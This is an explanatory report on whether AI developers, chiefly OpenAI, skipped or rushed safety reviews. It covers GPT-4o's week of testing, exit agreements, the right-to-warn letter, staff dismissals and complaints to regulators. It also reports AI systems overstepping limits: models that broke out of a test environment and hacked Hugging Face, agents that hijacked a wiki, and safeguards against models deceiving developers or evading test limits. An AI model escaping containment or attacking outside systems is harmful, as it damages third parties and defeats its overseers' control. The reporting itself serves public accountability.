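### A week to test GPT-4o

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o, a model it had launched that May.

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would rigorously test new versions of its technology for dangers such as help with bioweapons or cyberattacks. It also introduced a new testing protocol for catastrophic risks. Members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through this protocol, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in the *Post*'s report, which the Sun Journal reprinted. OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and staff had received invitations to a launch party before the testing started.

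All three spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. The remark could mean the team left out a required step or completed every step less carefully than it should have. An investigator would need to ask that person which step had failed.

A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, said the tests took place within a single week and that this was long enough to complete them, according to Barrett Media's *OpenAI Employees Believe Company Rushed Safety Protocol on GPT4-Omni* (2024). The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* quotes the same representative as saying the timing had been "squeezed". OpenAI's spokesperson acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the safety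 team but said the company hadn't cut corners, Windows Central reports.

Both sides therefore agree that the testing was hurried, and the evidence suggests that the review was shortened rather than skipped. Nobody named a required test that the team failed to run, or said that OpenAI released the model without the necessary approval.

A short review can be worse than a longer one even if it includes every test. Suppose a protocol has 30 tests and each takes one person a day. Three testers would need ten working days and six would need five, and both teams could truthfully report that they had run everything. But if an odd result turns up on the last day, the testers will have time to repeat the test and work out what went wrong only if the launch date can move.

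One employee complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. This suggests that the launch date might not have moved after a bad test result. But companies often plan events on the assumption that things will go well, and the invitations don't show that the leaders would have ignored a bad result. How OpenAI has handled actual bad results is better evidence, and the company reportedly delayed the launch of a version of Astra because of one in autumn 2026.

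Nobody outside the company could settle the matter. A White House spokeswoman said President Biden expected companies to meet their commitments on independent safety testing and transparency, but the commitments were voluntary.

### Claims from 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days, sometimes less than a week, to assess its most powerful models. Testers had six months to assess GPT-4. One current tester called this change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) gives a similar summary.

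The report suggests that the week spent testing GPT-4o had become normal, but the complaint is about testing times in general, not about a required test being skipped before a particular launch. Testing times are also hard to compare across models, since a company may have automated work that staff once did by hand.

In February 2026, outside AI safety experts, including the watchdog group the Midas Project, said OpenAI had failed to put safeguards in place for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The safeguards were meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against them when they use it heavily inside the company. The claim concerns missing safeguards rather than a missing review, but the critics argued that the framework made the safeguards compulsory.

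OpenAI replied that the framework required these protections only where high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026). As with GPT-4 Turbo, the argument was about whether the rule applied. But OpenAI had published its rule, so outsiders could make the case without a source inside the company.

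The dispute resumed in July 2026, after two other OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, said the model behind the hack clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. His question is reasonable for the newer models, which reportedly worked independently for days, but the hack doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, which may have been less capable.

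Johnson and other experts also argued that the newer models might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had pledged to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. If the models had reached it and OpenAI kept developing them without those safeguards, it would have bypassed one of its most important controls.

But Johnson himself pointed out that the definition is vague. It refers to finding previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and those used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough to meet it. OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. It promised a technical report, which it published on August 26 alongside reports by two independent research firms (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

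Insiders' warnings about the incident don't amount to a claim of a skipped review either. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport, summarising reporting in the *Financial Times*, says OpenAI had been warned of a possible "breakaway hacking incident". Early tests had shown that the company lacked the right safeguards to stop models from planning to get round the limits of their test environment, and staff were reportedly unsurprised when it happened. The criticism is that OpenAI didn't do enough about the problem the tests had revealed.

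Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In their open letter to the company's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni defend their conduct and call for continued work with outside auditors. They don't allege that any named model skipped its review.

### Cases in which outsiders came first

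The agent incidents of 2026 suggest that insiders don't always find out first. Hugging Face detected an intrusion itself and announced it in mid-July, suspecting an AI agent. OpenAI said the following week that its models were responsible, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

Michael Dalton, a security engineer at OpenAI, said at a conference in August that staff didn't realise the company's models had broken out for a second time until Hugging Face disclosed it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Because nobody at OpenAI had noticed the breakout, staff hadn't been keeping quiet about the hack, and no hotline or legal protection could have produced an earlier tip.

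In another incident, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew about it for months before independent researchers revealed it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents.

No AI developer appears to have been the first to reveal that it had released a model without a required review. Companies do sometimes volunteer bad news about what their models did. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity". Anthropic has said that its models hacked outside companies in three cases, which it linked to a contractor's mistake in setting up the tests.

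This difference probably arises because the two kinds of failure leave different traces. A hacked company has its own logs and a strong reason to examine them, so it can discover an attack even if the developer says nothing. A skipped review leaves no traces on anyone else's computers. The public learned about the reviews of the three GPT-4 models only because insiders talked, which took between two months and two and a half years.

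The table includes GPT-5.3-Codex for comparison, though that claim came from outsiders and concerns a safeguard.

| | GPT-4 in India | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule said to apply | Joint safety board reviews a model before its first release | Safety board reviews new models | Protocol for catastrophic risks; promise to the White House | Safeguards against misalignment for a "High" model |
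| Allegation | Microsoft tested the model on the public before approval | Altman wrongly said lawyers had cleared the model to skip review | OpenAI squeezed the tests into a week to meet a launch date | OpenAI left out the safeguards |
| How the speakers knew | Kokotajlo and McCauley from others; Campbell's source unclear | Murati spoke to both Altman and Kwon | Three anonymous people familiar with the matter; a preparedness team representative | Outsiders relied on the published framework |
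| When it became public | June 2024, about a year and a half after the test | Sworn testimony in May 2026, two and a half years after launch | July 2024, two months after launch | February 2026, soon after the "High" rating |
| Company's answer | Microsoft denied using GPT-4, then confirmed it | OpenAI called the lawsuit an attack by a competitor | Stressful, but no corners cut | The rule didn't apply without long-range autonomy |
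| What is established | The test used GPT-4; insiders, one under oath, say approval was missing | Murati swore that Kwon's account differed and that the review went ahead | Testing took one week; no omitted test identified | Unresolved |

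## Exit agreements, dismissals and the 2024 right-to-warn letter

The insiders who spoke about GPT-4's reviews did so months or years after the events. Contracts, money and fear can keep people quiet for that long, and OpenAI used all three in its exit paperwork until May 2024.

### What keeps insiders quiet

An evaluator who knows that a required test never ran may be reluctant to give details because of a confidentiality duty. The evaluator may also have signed a non-disparagement agreement, which can forbid even criticism based on public facts.

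A dismissed employee also usually loses any unvested equity, meaning equity the employee does not yet own. If an evaluator with $1 million in unvested equity sees a 10% chance of being dismissed for speaking up, the expected loss is $100,000 before counting lost salary, and there is normally no reward to offset it.

Some people also doubt that anyone will act. Daniel Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that in 2023 he had urged OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to "pivot to safety", and that Altman seemed to agree but little changed. *OpenAI #8*, from the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, quotes the interview. Platformer describes a similar pattern across the technology industry, in which executives lose enthusiasm for a safety team, its members speak out, and the company dissolves the team and declares safety to be everyone's job.

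### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kokotajlo had worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years when he announced his resignation in April 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. He didn't mention the exit agreement at first. On 11 May he wrote in a comment that he had refused to sign it, and that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at between $1.7 million and $2 million, according to AIWI.

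The journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox on 17 May. People who signed could never criticise OpenAI in public or do anything that might hurt its finances or reputation. They also couldn't reveal what the agreement contained or that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms risked losing vested equity. Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI's paperwork and messages made it clear he would lose his after 60 days. AIWI dates the practice to 2017.

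Nearly everyone seems to have signed, and the secrecy clause helped keep the agreements hidden because signers couldn't explain why they had gone quiet. Outsiders learned of the terms only after a departing employee had, he believed, given up most of his family's wealth.

OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article's publication, and the next day Altman posted that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. He apologised and said he hadn't known that the paperwork allowed this. Vox then reported evidence that OpenAI's senior leaders, including Altman, had known of the provisions and approved them.

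A memo to current and former staff said that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. Kokotajlo should therefore have kept his. The company also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreement and to release former staff from existing ones, except where the clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise the employee. That exception may matter because senior people are more likely both to negotiate mutual terms when they leave and to know about a management override.

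It is hard to tell how many people OpenAI released. AIWI counts five who have said publicly that they were released, while a LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 may have signed. Five is a minimum, since most of the others would have had little reason to announce it.

The reform also did not change confidentiality duties. Kokotajlo pointed out that he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined and was "still not completely free to speak".

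OpenAI's promises didn't change the law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that OpenAI or any other developer could propose similar terms again. A court might refuse to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit can deter even people who would probably win.

Such agreements also make silence less informative. In the earlier example, an outsider put the chance that a review had been skipped at 20%, then lowered it to about 13% because five former employees stayed silent. If an exit agreement cut each person's chance of speaking from one in ten to one in fifty, the same silence would lower the estimate only to about 18%.

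### Other developers' contracts

Anthropic's standard severance agreements had non-disparagement terms too. After people began discussing them publicly in July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June. McCandlish added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the existing terms, at least against people who raised safety concerns.

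These terms were probably less coercive than OpenAI's. Severance is normally extra money that a company offers to people it is letting go, so someone who refused to sign would have lost a payment they had not yet earned. OpenAI threatened to take away pay that people had already earned. Still, signing could have had much the same effect on an evaluator who wanted to report a skipped review.

Much less is known about contracts at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

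### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after the Vox article, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter with 13 signatories. Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee, organised the letter, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group for free.

Thirteen current and former employees signed the 2024 right-to-warn letter, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Four of the five current employees signed anonymously, all four of them from OpenAI, while only two of the eight former employees did. You would expect this difference if current staff feared for their jobs, but 13 people are too few to prove much. The well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

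The signatories argue that AI companies know a great deal that the public doesn't about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. The companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and at the time had only weak obligations to share what they knew with governments. Until governments oversee them effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies, which may be failing to act.

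The letter doesn't allege that anyone skipped a safety review. It mentions no model, launch or test, and accuses no particular company. Neel Nanda, the only current employee who signed by name, wrote that he had nothing he currently wanted to warn about at Google DeepMind or at Anthropic, his previous employer. Ziegler left OpenAI in 2021, about two years before it released GPT-4, so he could not have seen the reviews of its recent models from the inside. Kokotajlo did raise a specific case, Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, but in the *New York Times* rather than in the letter.

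The letter is good evidence that some staff distrusted the available channels and feared retaliation. It provides almost no evidence about whether any particular review took place, because people who only wanted better protection had as much reason to sign as people who had seen a review bypassed.

### Risks that are not yet illegal

The signatories also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Skipping a safety review can be legal, so these protections may not cover an employee who reports it.

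Bullock and Arnold illustrate the same view with a hypothetical case. A company finds in testing that its new model can, with some effort, be made to plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get round, publicly misdescribes the test results and releases the model. An employee reports this in confidence to a government agency, and the company fires them. Bullock and Arnold doubted that the employee would have had any legal recourse under the law as it stood in mid-2025, because California's main whistleblower statute protected only reports of lawbreaking.

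The whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn disagreed. He said that about 45 states, including California, make public policy exceptions that can protect someone who reports a valid concern about a catastrophe, even if nobody broke a law (Whistleblower Network News, *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections*, 2024).

Kohn may be right about how a court would eventually rule. But an evaluator deciding whether to speak has to consider that they could lose the case or spend years on it, so uncertain protection may not be much better to them than none. California has since passed a law that protects some disclosures about AI risks.

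### The four principles

The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. No agreement that forbids criticism of the company over "risk-related concerns", and no retaliation for such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other economic benefits.
2. A verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take these concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
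3. A culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first.

The word "verifiably" matters in the second principle because most hotlines promise not to identify a reporter, but the reporter can't check that they will keep the promise. Including an independent organisation would also help when the chief executive ordered the bypass, because the report would reach somebody the chief executive doesn't employ.

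In response to the letter, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, OpenAI also pointed to its anonymous hotline and to a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and company safety leaders. These measures meet part of the letter's second principle, but both are internal to the company. Google declined to comment to the *New York Times*.

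Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who replied at much greater length, supported some form of whistleblower protection and thought public discussion of the risks critically important. But he argued that the letter would let safety staff disclose confidential material whenever they judged it right, which he called "obviously crazy". Secrets from a leading AI company can be dangerous in themselves, for example if they help someone else build a powerful model. Achiam also thought the letter would damage a useful bargain in which AI companies let their staff worry about catastrophe in public, provided they don't leak. He would have accepted a narrower request for the right to discuss risks without disclosing confidential material.

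Mowshowitz was more sympathetic to the signatories but also thought they were asking for a lot in the fourth principle. He suggested that if no process exists, or the process has failed, it may be better to keep the rule against leaking and accept that somebody will have to break it in a true emergency and face the consequences.

Bullock and Arnold are similarly concerned that an overly broad whistleblower law could let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to a competitor without punishment. They praise a federal bill that would cover reports made inside the company or to the government, but not to journalists or watchdog groups.

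The vagueness of "risk-related concerns" adds to the problem, since the letter's examples run from worsening inequality to human extinction. A complaint about AI's effect on wages would seem to qualify just as much as a report that nobody had tested a model for help with biological weapons. The fourth principle also leaves open who decides that other processes have failed. An employee whose report ends in a finding of "no breach" may sincerely believe the process failed, while the company believes it worked.

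Most of these objections are weaker when the concern is a skipped review. An employee can report one by saying which model the company released, which step was missing and who should have approved it, without revealing how the model works or what the tests found. A developer that rejects the fourth principle as it stands could still promise not to punish anyone for disclosing these facts to the board or a regulator. It might still object to the public learning them because they could embarrass the company, but that is a much weaker reason for secrecy than danger.

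### How far companies have adopted them

The table draws mainly on AIWI's account of company policies, most of which describes the position in early 2026.

| Principle | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to criticise without losing equity | Mostly adopted for former staff, except where terms are mutual | Mostly adopted | Google discloses some protection; Meta and xAI disclose none |
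| Verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body | Partly: anonymous hotline, and recognition of the right to go to regulators | Partly: anonymous reports to a company officer | No full policy published |
| Culture of open criticism | Disputed since the dismissals of October 2026 | Hard to judge from outside | Hard to judge from outside |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential risk information as a last resort | No known promise | No known promise | No known promise |

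The companies have made the most progress on the first principle, which is easy for them to adopt and addresses a practice that had already caused a scandal at OpenAI. They have made no visible progress on the fourth. An insider at a leading developer can therefore criticise it more freely than in early 2024, but still takes a serious risk by publishing the details of a missing review.

### Dismissals before October 2026

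In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder, citing The Information. Both had worked on safety, and Aschenbrenner belonged to the team that Jan Leike co-led.

Aschenbrenner later gave his own version in a podcast interview, which Mowshowitz summarises. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI did too little to protect its models and technical secrets from foreign spies. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board, and human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. When the company dismissed him, he says, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

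OpenAI's official reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner was mainly a leak. He had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers six months earlier, and says he had first removed the confidential parts. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, which he says was already public. OpenAI dismissed him shortly before equity worth nearly $1 million was due to vest. He says OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed the exit documents, and that he refused.

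This is one side of the story, and Mowshowitz had seen no reply from OpenAI more than a week after the interview. Aschenbrenner's complaint was also about security against spies, not a skipped review. But if staff get a warning for writing to the board, they are less likely to tell it about a chief executive who overrides a safety review.

Another dispute concerned Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed OpenAI's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* that OpenAI says it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. People who raise concerns can also break rules, so the order of events alone doesn't show why a company fired someone.

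### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the hack independently. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

The three researchers allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to the first reports (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, summarising the *Wall Street Journal*). OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

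On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, which had published an article about how hard the model was to monitor. They wrote that the abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak, and feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or cutting outside auditors' access.

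Each of them also described the reason OpenAI had given, in posts that Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and other reports quote:

- Korbak said the company told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she said she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it hadn't done so.
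- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that it doesn't dismiss anyone for raising concerns. It said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). In the same statement, OpenAI praised their contributions and their willingness to challenge ideas. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct,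 but did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, which rules they broke or who carried out the investigation. It may have good reasons, such as the privacy of former staff or the risk of a lawsuit, but outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence is. The researchers' accounts could also leave out facts that don't suit them.

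Even if OpenAI did fire Korbak over his contact with METR, this wouldn't settle whether it retaliated. A company can reasonably discipline a contact person for giving an evaluator material the company never agreed to share, but not for answering questions it had asked the evaluator to investigate. Comparing Korbak's messages with the written terms of METR's investigation should show which he did. It would also help to know whether OpenAI has dismissed other staff for similar breaches unrelated to safety. If it usually gives them a warning, the researchers' version becomes more likely.

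Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch, who support AI whistleblowers, side with the researchers in a Fortune commentary, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). They point out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed an accord with the White House that commits companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. They add that OpenAI reportedly told Balesni it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. The commentary is advocates' opinion, and its argument that companies can't be trusted to police themselves relies partly on the researchers' disputed account. The timing is awkward for OpenAI but doesn't show why it dismissed them.

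The fear that OpenAI would stop working with METR has not come true so far. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), published in mid-November, the company announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. The agreements don't show whether the remaining staff feel free to talk to those assessors. If they do, the assessors could help confirm a report of a skipped review. A board could get some idea by checking whether reports to the company's hotline fell after October, and by asking the assessors whether staff had become more guarded.

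### How often people suffer for reporting

A few disputed dismissals can't show how common retaliation is. The most relevant number still comes from the corporate fraud study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in which 82% of named whistleblowers alleged that they had suffered for speaking up.

The 82% figure probably describes fewer than 20 people, because employees exposed only about 26 of the frauds and nearly half of these whistleblowers stayed anonymous. These employees had all exposed frauds big enough to attract national news coverage, and the researchers recorded what the employees alleged, not what a court found.

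The same study's figures for auditors are better evidence because they include a comparison group. Auditors who exposed a fraud were about 35 percentage points more likely to lose the client than those who had not. Both groups audited companies that got into trouble, so the trouble alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though some clients may have changed auditors for other reasons. The result is a warning for outside evaluators of AI models, who also depend on the company they examine for access and sometimes for money.

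Companies' own records may make the problem look much smaller than it is. Organisations in NAVEX's data confirmed only 16% of retaliation reports, and many people who suffer retaliation may never complain. Suppose 1,000 employees report misconduct and 100 of them suffer retaliation. If 40 of those 100 complain, 20 others complain mistakenly, and the company confirms 16% of the 60 complaints, it will record about ten cases. The board would see retaliation against 1% of reporters when the true figure was 10%.

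Several signatories of the right-to-warn letter have done well since. According to AIWI, Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, Ziegler and William Saunders work at Anthropic, and Jacob Hilton runs a research nonprofit. Signing a public letter evidently didn't keep them from working in the field. But the letter made no specific accusations, and the people with the most to lose may have been among the six who signed anonymously or the many who didn't sign.

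A large AI developer could measure retaliation better than any of these sources does. It could compare staff who had reported a concern with colleagues in similar jobs who had not, and check two years later how many in each group had left, been promoted or received a pay rise. People who report may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and anonymous reporters would be missing, but a large gap would be hard to explain without retaliation. Someone outside management would have to do the analysis, because the data would identify people who had complained about management.

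## Complaints to regulators and the laws that protect insiders

An insider who doesn't trust the company to investigate its own leaders can go to a government agency. AI company staff have made well-known complaints to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. Neither agency is responsible for checking AI safety reviews, so a complaint has to fall under a law about something else.

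### What a regulator can do with a tip

A regulator can demand documents and sworn testimony from a company, its former staff and its business partners, and anyone who lies or destroys evidence risks prosecution. The company's own investigator can't force anyone to talk and has little power over people who have left. In the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, Murati described her conversations with Altman and Kwon only when lawyers questioned her under oath. A regulator with a prompt tip and a legal reason to investigate could have asked her about them within weeks of the launch.

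Regulators can also protect a source's identity. The SEC accepts anonymous tips and, with some exceptions, must not reveal information that would identify a whistleblower. This works less well in a small team, because the company may be able to narrow down who talked if a regulator demands the log of one particular test.

Some regulators also pay whistleblowers. The SEC gives people who volunteer original information between 10% and 30% of the money collected if the information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists reporting inside the company first among the factors that can raise the percentage. That fiscal year, the SEC reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long to report, and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. An evaluator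 who had signed an incomplete test report might have an award reduced for the second reason.

The SEC enforces only securities law, and skipping a safety review doesn't in itself break that law. It could do so if the company had told investors that it tests every model before release. Private companies can also mislead their investors, but the case would be easier to make against a listed company that has published detailed statements about its risks.

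### How many tips lead to a result

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. That year, it awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and refused awards to 275. Even excluding the tips from those two people, the SEC gave awards to about one person for every 310 tips it received.

SEC whistleblower awards rose in fiscal 2026. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, counts 65 awards worth more than $158 million in total. Smoak, who writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, still thinks the agency has become stingier.

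The share of tips that are true may be higher than the one in 310 these figures suggest. Cases take years, so most people who won awards in 2025 had sent their tips much earlier. A true tip also earns nothing if the penalty is too small, if someone else reported the information first or if investigators already had it. One whistleblower in the 2025 report helped the SEC understand complicated transactions and identify witnesses, but received no payment because the agency had not yet collected any money.

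The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that the SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds in fiscal 2025, and that it closed 1,095 investigations without enforcement action. The SEC (2026) reports that it filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026. If the number of tips stayed about the same, there were more than 150 for every action, and some of those actions will have started without a tip.

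An AI evaluator who writes to the SEC will probably hear nothing for a long time. Outsiders can't conclude much from the absence of a public case, because most complaints, including some accurate ones, never lead to one.

### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI

In the summer of 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC about OpenAI. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed it with a letter to the agency's chair on 1 July. The *Washington Post* obtained the letter and published it on 13 July.

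The complaint relied on an SEC rule that forbids companies to impede people from reporting possible securities violations to it, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. According to KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's law firm, the letter identified at least four violations in OpenAI's employment agreements:

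- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, although the agreements contained violations.
- Staff had to give up rewards that Congress had created to encourage reporting.

The consent rule would be especially damaging in cases of management override. An evaluator who wanted to report the chief executive would first have had to ask the company for permission, which would have revealed the complaint and who was making it. Giving up the reward removes the main financial reason to take that risk.

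The SEC had punished similar terms before. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they needed the legal department's approval before discussing the matter, although the agency knew of nobody the warning had silenced. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, an energy company, $225,000 for making departing staff waive whistleblower rewards. Monolith was privately held, so being private would not have protected OpenAI.

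In a letter, the whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure clause, fine the company for each improper agreement, and require it to inform past and current staff of their rights and correct its culture of secrecy. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* attributes the letter to "one or more" people, so the number of insiders behind it is unclear.

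The public allegations are only that OpenAI unlawfully restricted its staff from reporting. None of the four alleged violations concerns a skipped safety review, though the complaint itself is confidential and could contain more. Readers could easily think the complaint was about rushed safety testing, because the *Post* published its story about the rushed testing of GPT-4o one day before it published the letter.

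Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has campaigned against restrictive non-disclosure agreements for years, connected the two stories in a letter to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) described the rushed testing, citing the newspaper and not the whistleblowers. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had asked since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities and whether the company had let them, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced in that time. He requested answers by 15 August.

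The second question was well chosen, because a consent rule should leave a record of requests. But an answer of "none" could mean that nobody had anything to report or that employees were afraid to ask for consent. Grassley didn't ask for GPT-4o's test records, which would have shown more about the safety review.

OpenAI had already begun to change its exit terms, and the policy it published that October recognises employees' right to go to government agencies. The complaint and Grassley's letter may have influenced the policy, but by then the company was under pressure from several sources. The SEC investigates in private, so silence from the agency would not mean it had found the contracts lawful.

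### Complaints about products and complaints from outside

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, wrote to the FTC in March 2024 about Copilot Designer, a Microsoft image generator built on an OpenAI model. He had tested it and found that it produced violent and sexualised pictures in response to innocent requests. He told the FTC that he had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, and that the company had refused. He also asked Microsoft's board for an independent review of how the company handled such reports.

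Jones alleged that Microsoft had left known faults in a product already on sale. That doesn't show that anyone skipped a review before the release, since Microsoft could have completed every test and accepted the risk, or the tests could have missed the problem. His complaint was also much easier to check than one about a missing review, because outsiders could look for the faults by using the product but couldn't confirm a skipped test that way. CNBC's reporters typed in similar requests and got similar pictures, and Microsoft soon blocked some of the terms.

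A robotics case comes closer to a bypass. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company under California law. He alleged that it had gutted a safety plan after showing it to investors, and had fired him for warning that its robots were strong enough to fracture a skull. Figure said it had fired him for poor performance. If a court finds that the company dropped steps it had committed to, this would be a bypass reported by an insider, though robots are tested differently from language models.

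Outside groups also file complaints, and headlines don't always distinguish these groups from whistleblowers. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, asked the FTC to stop further releases of GPT models. Its complaint quoted risks that OpenAI had described in its published safety document for GPT-4. The Midas Project's argument about GPT-5.3-Codex also relied on a published framework. Such groups can show that a company's public statements conflict with its conduct, but they can't tell whether the company ran a particular safety test.

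It's harder to tell who prompted the FTC's own investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reports that the inquiry began in the summer of 2026. The FTC doesn't normally reveal its sources, so insiders may have helped. But it didn't need them to start, because Hugging Face had disclosed the hack of its systems in July.

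### What California's SB 53 protects

The complaint against OpenAI had to rely on securities law because no American law dealt specifically with AI whistleblowers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first major one. To see how far it and the other laws go, suppose a large developer releases a model without a test that its own safety framework requires, nothing goes wrong, and an evaluator reports the missing test.

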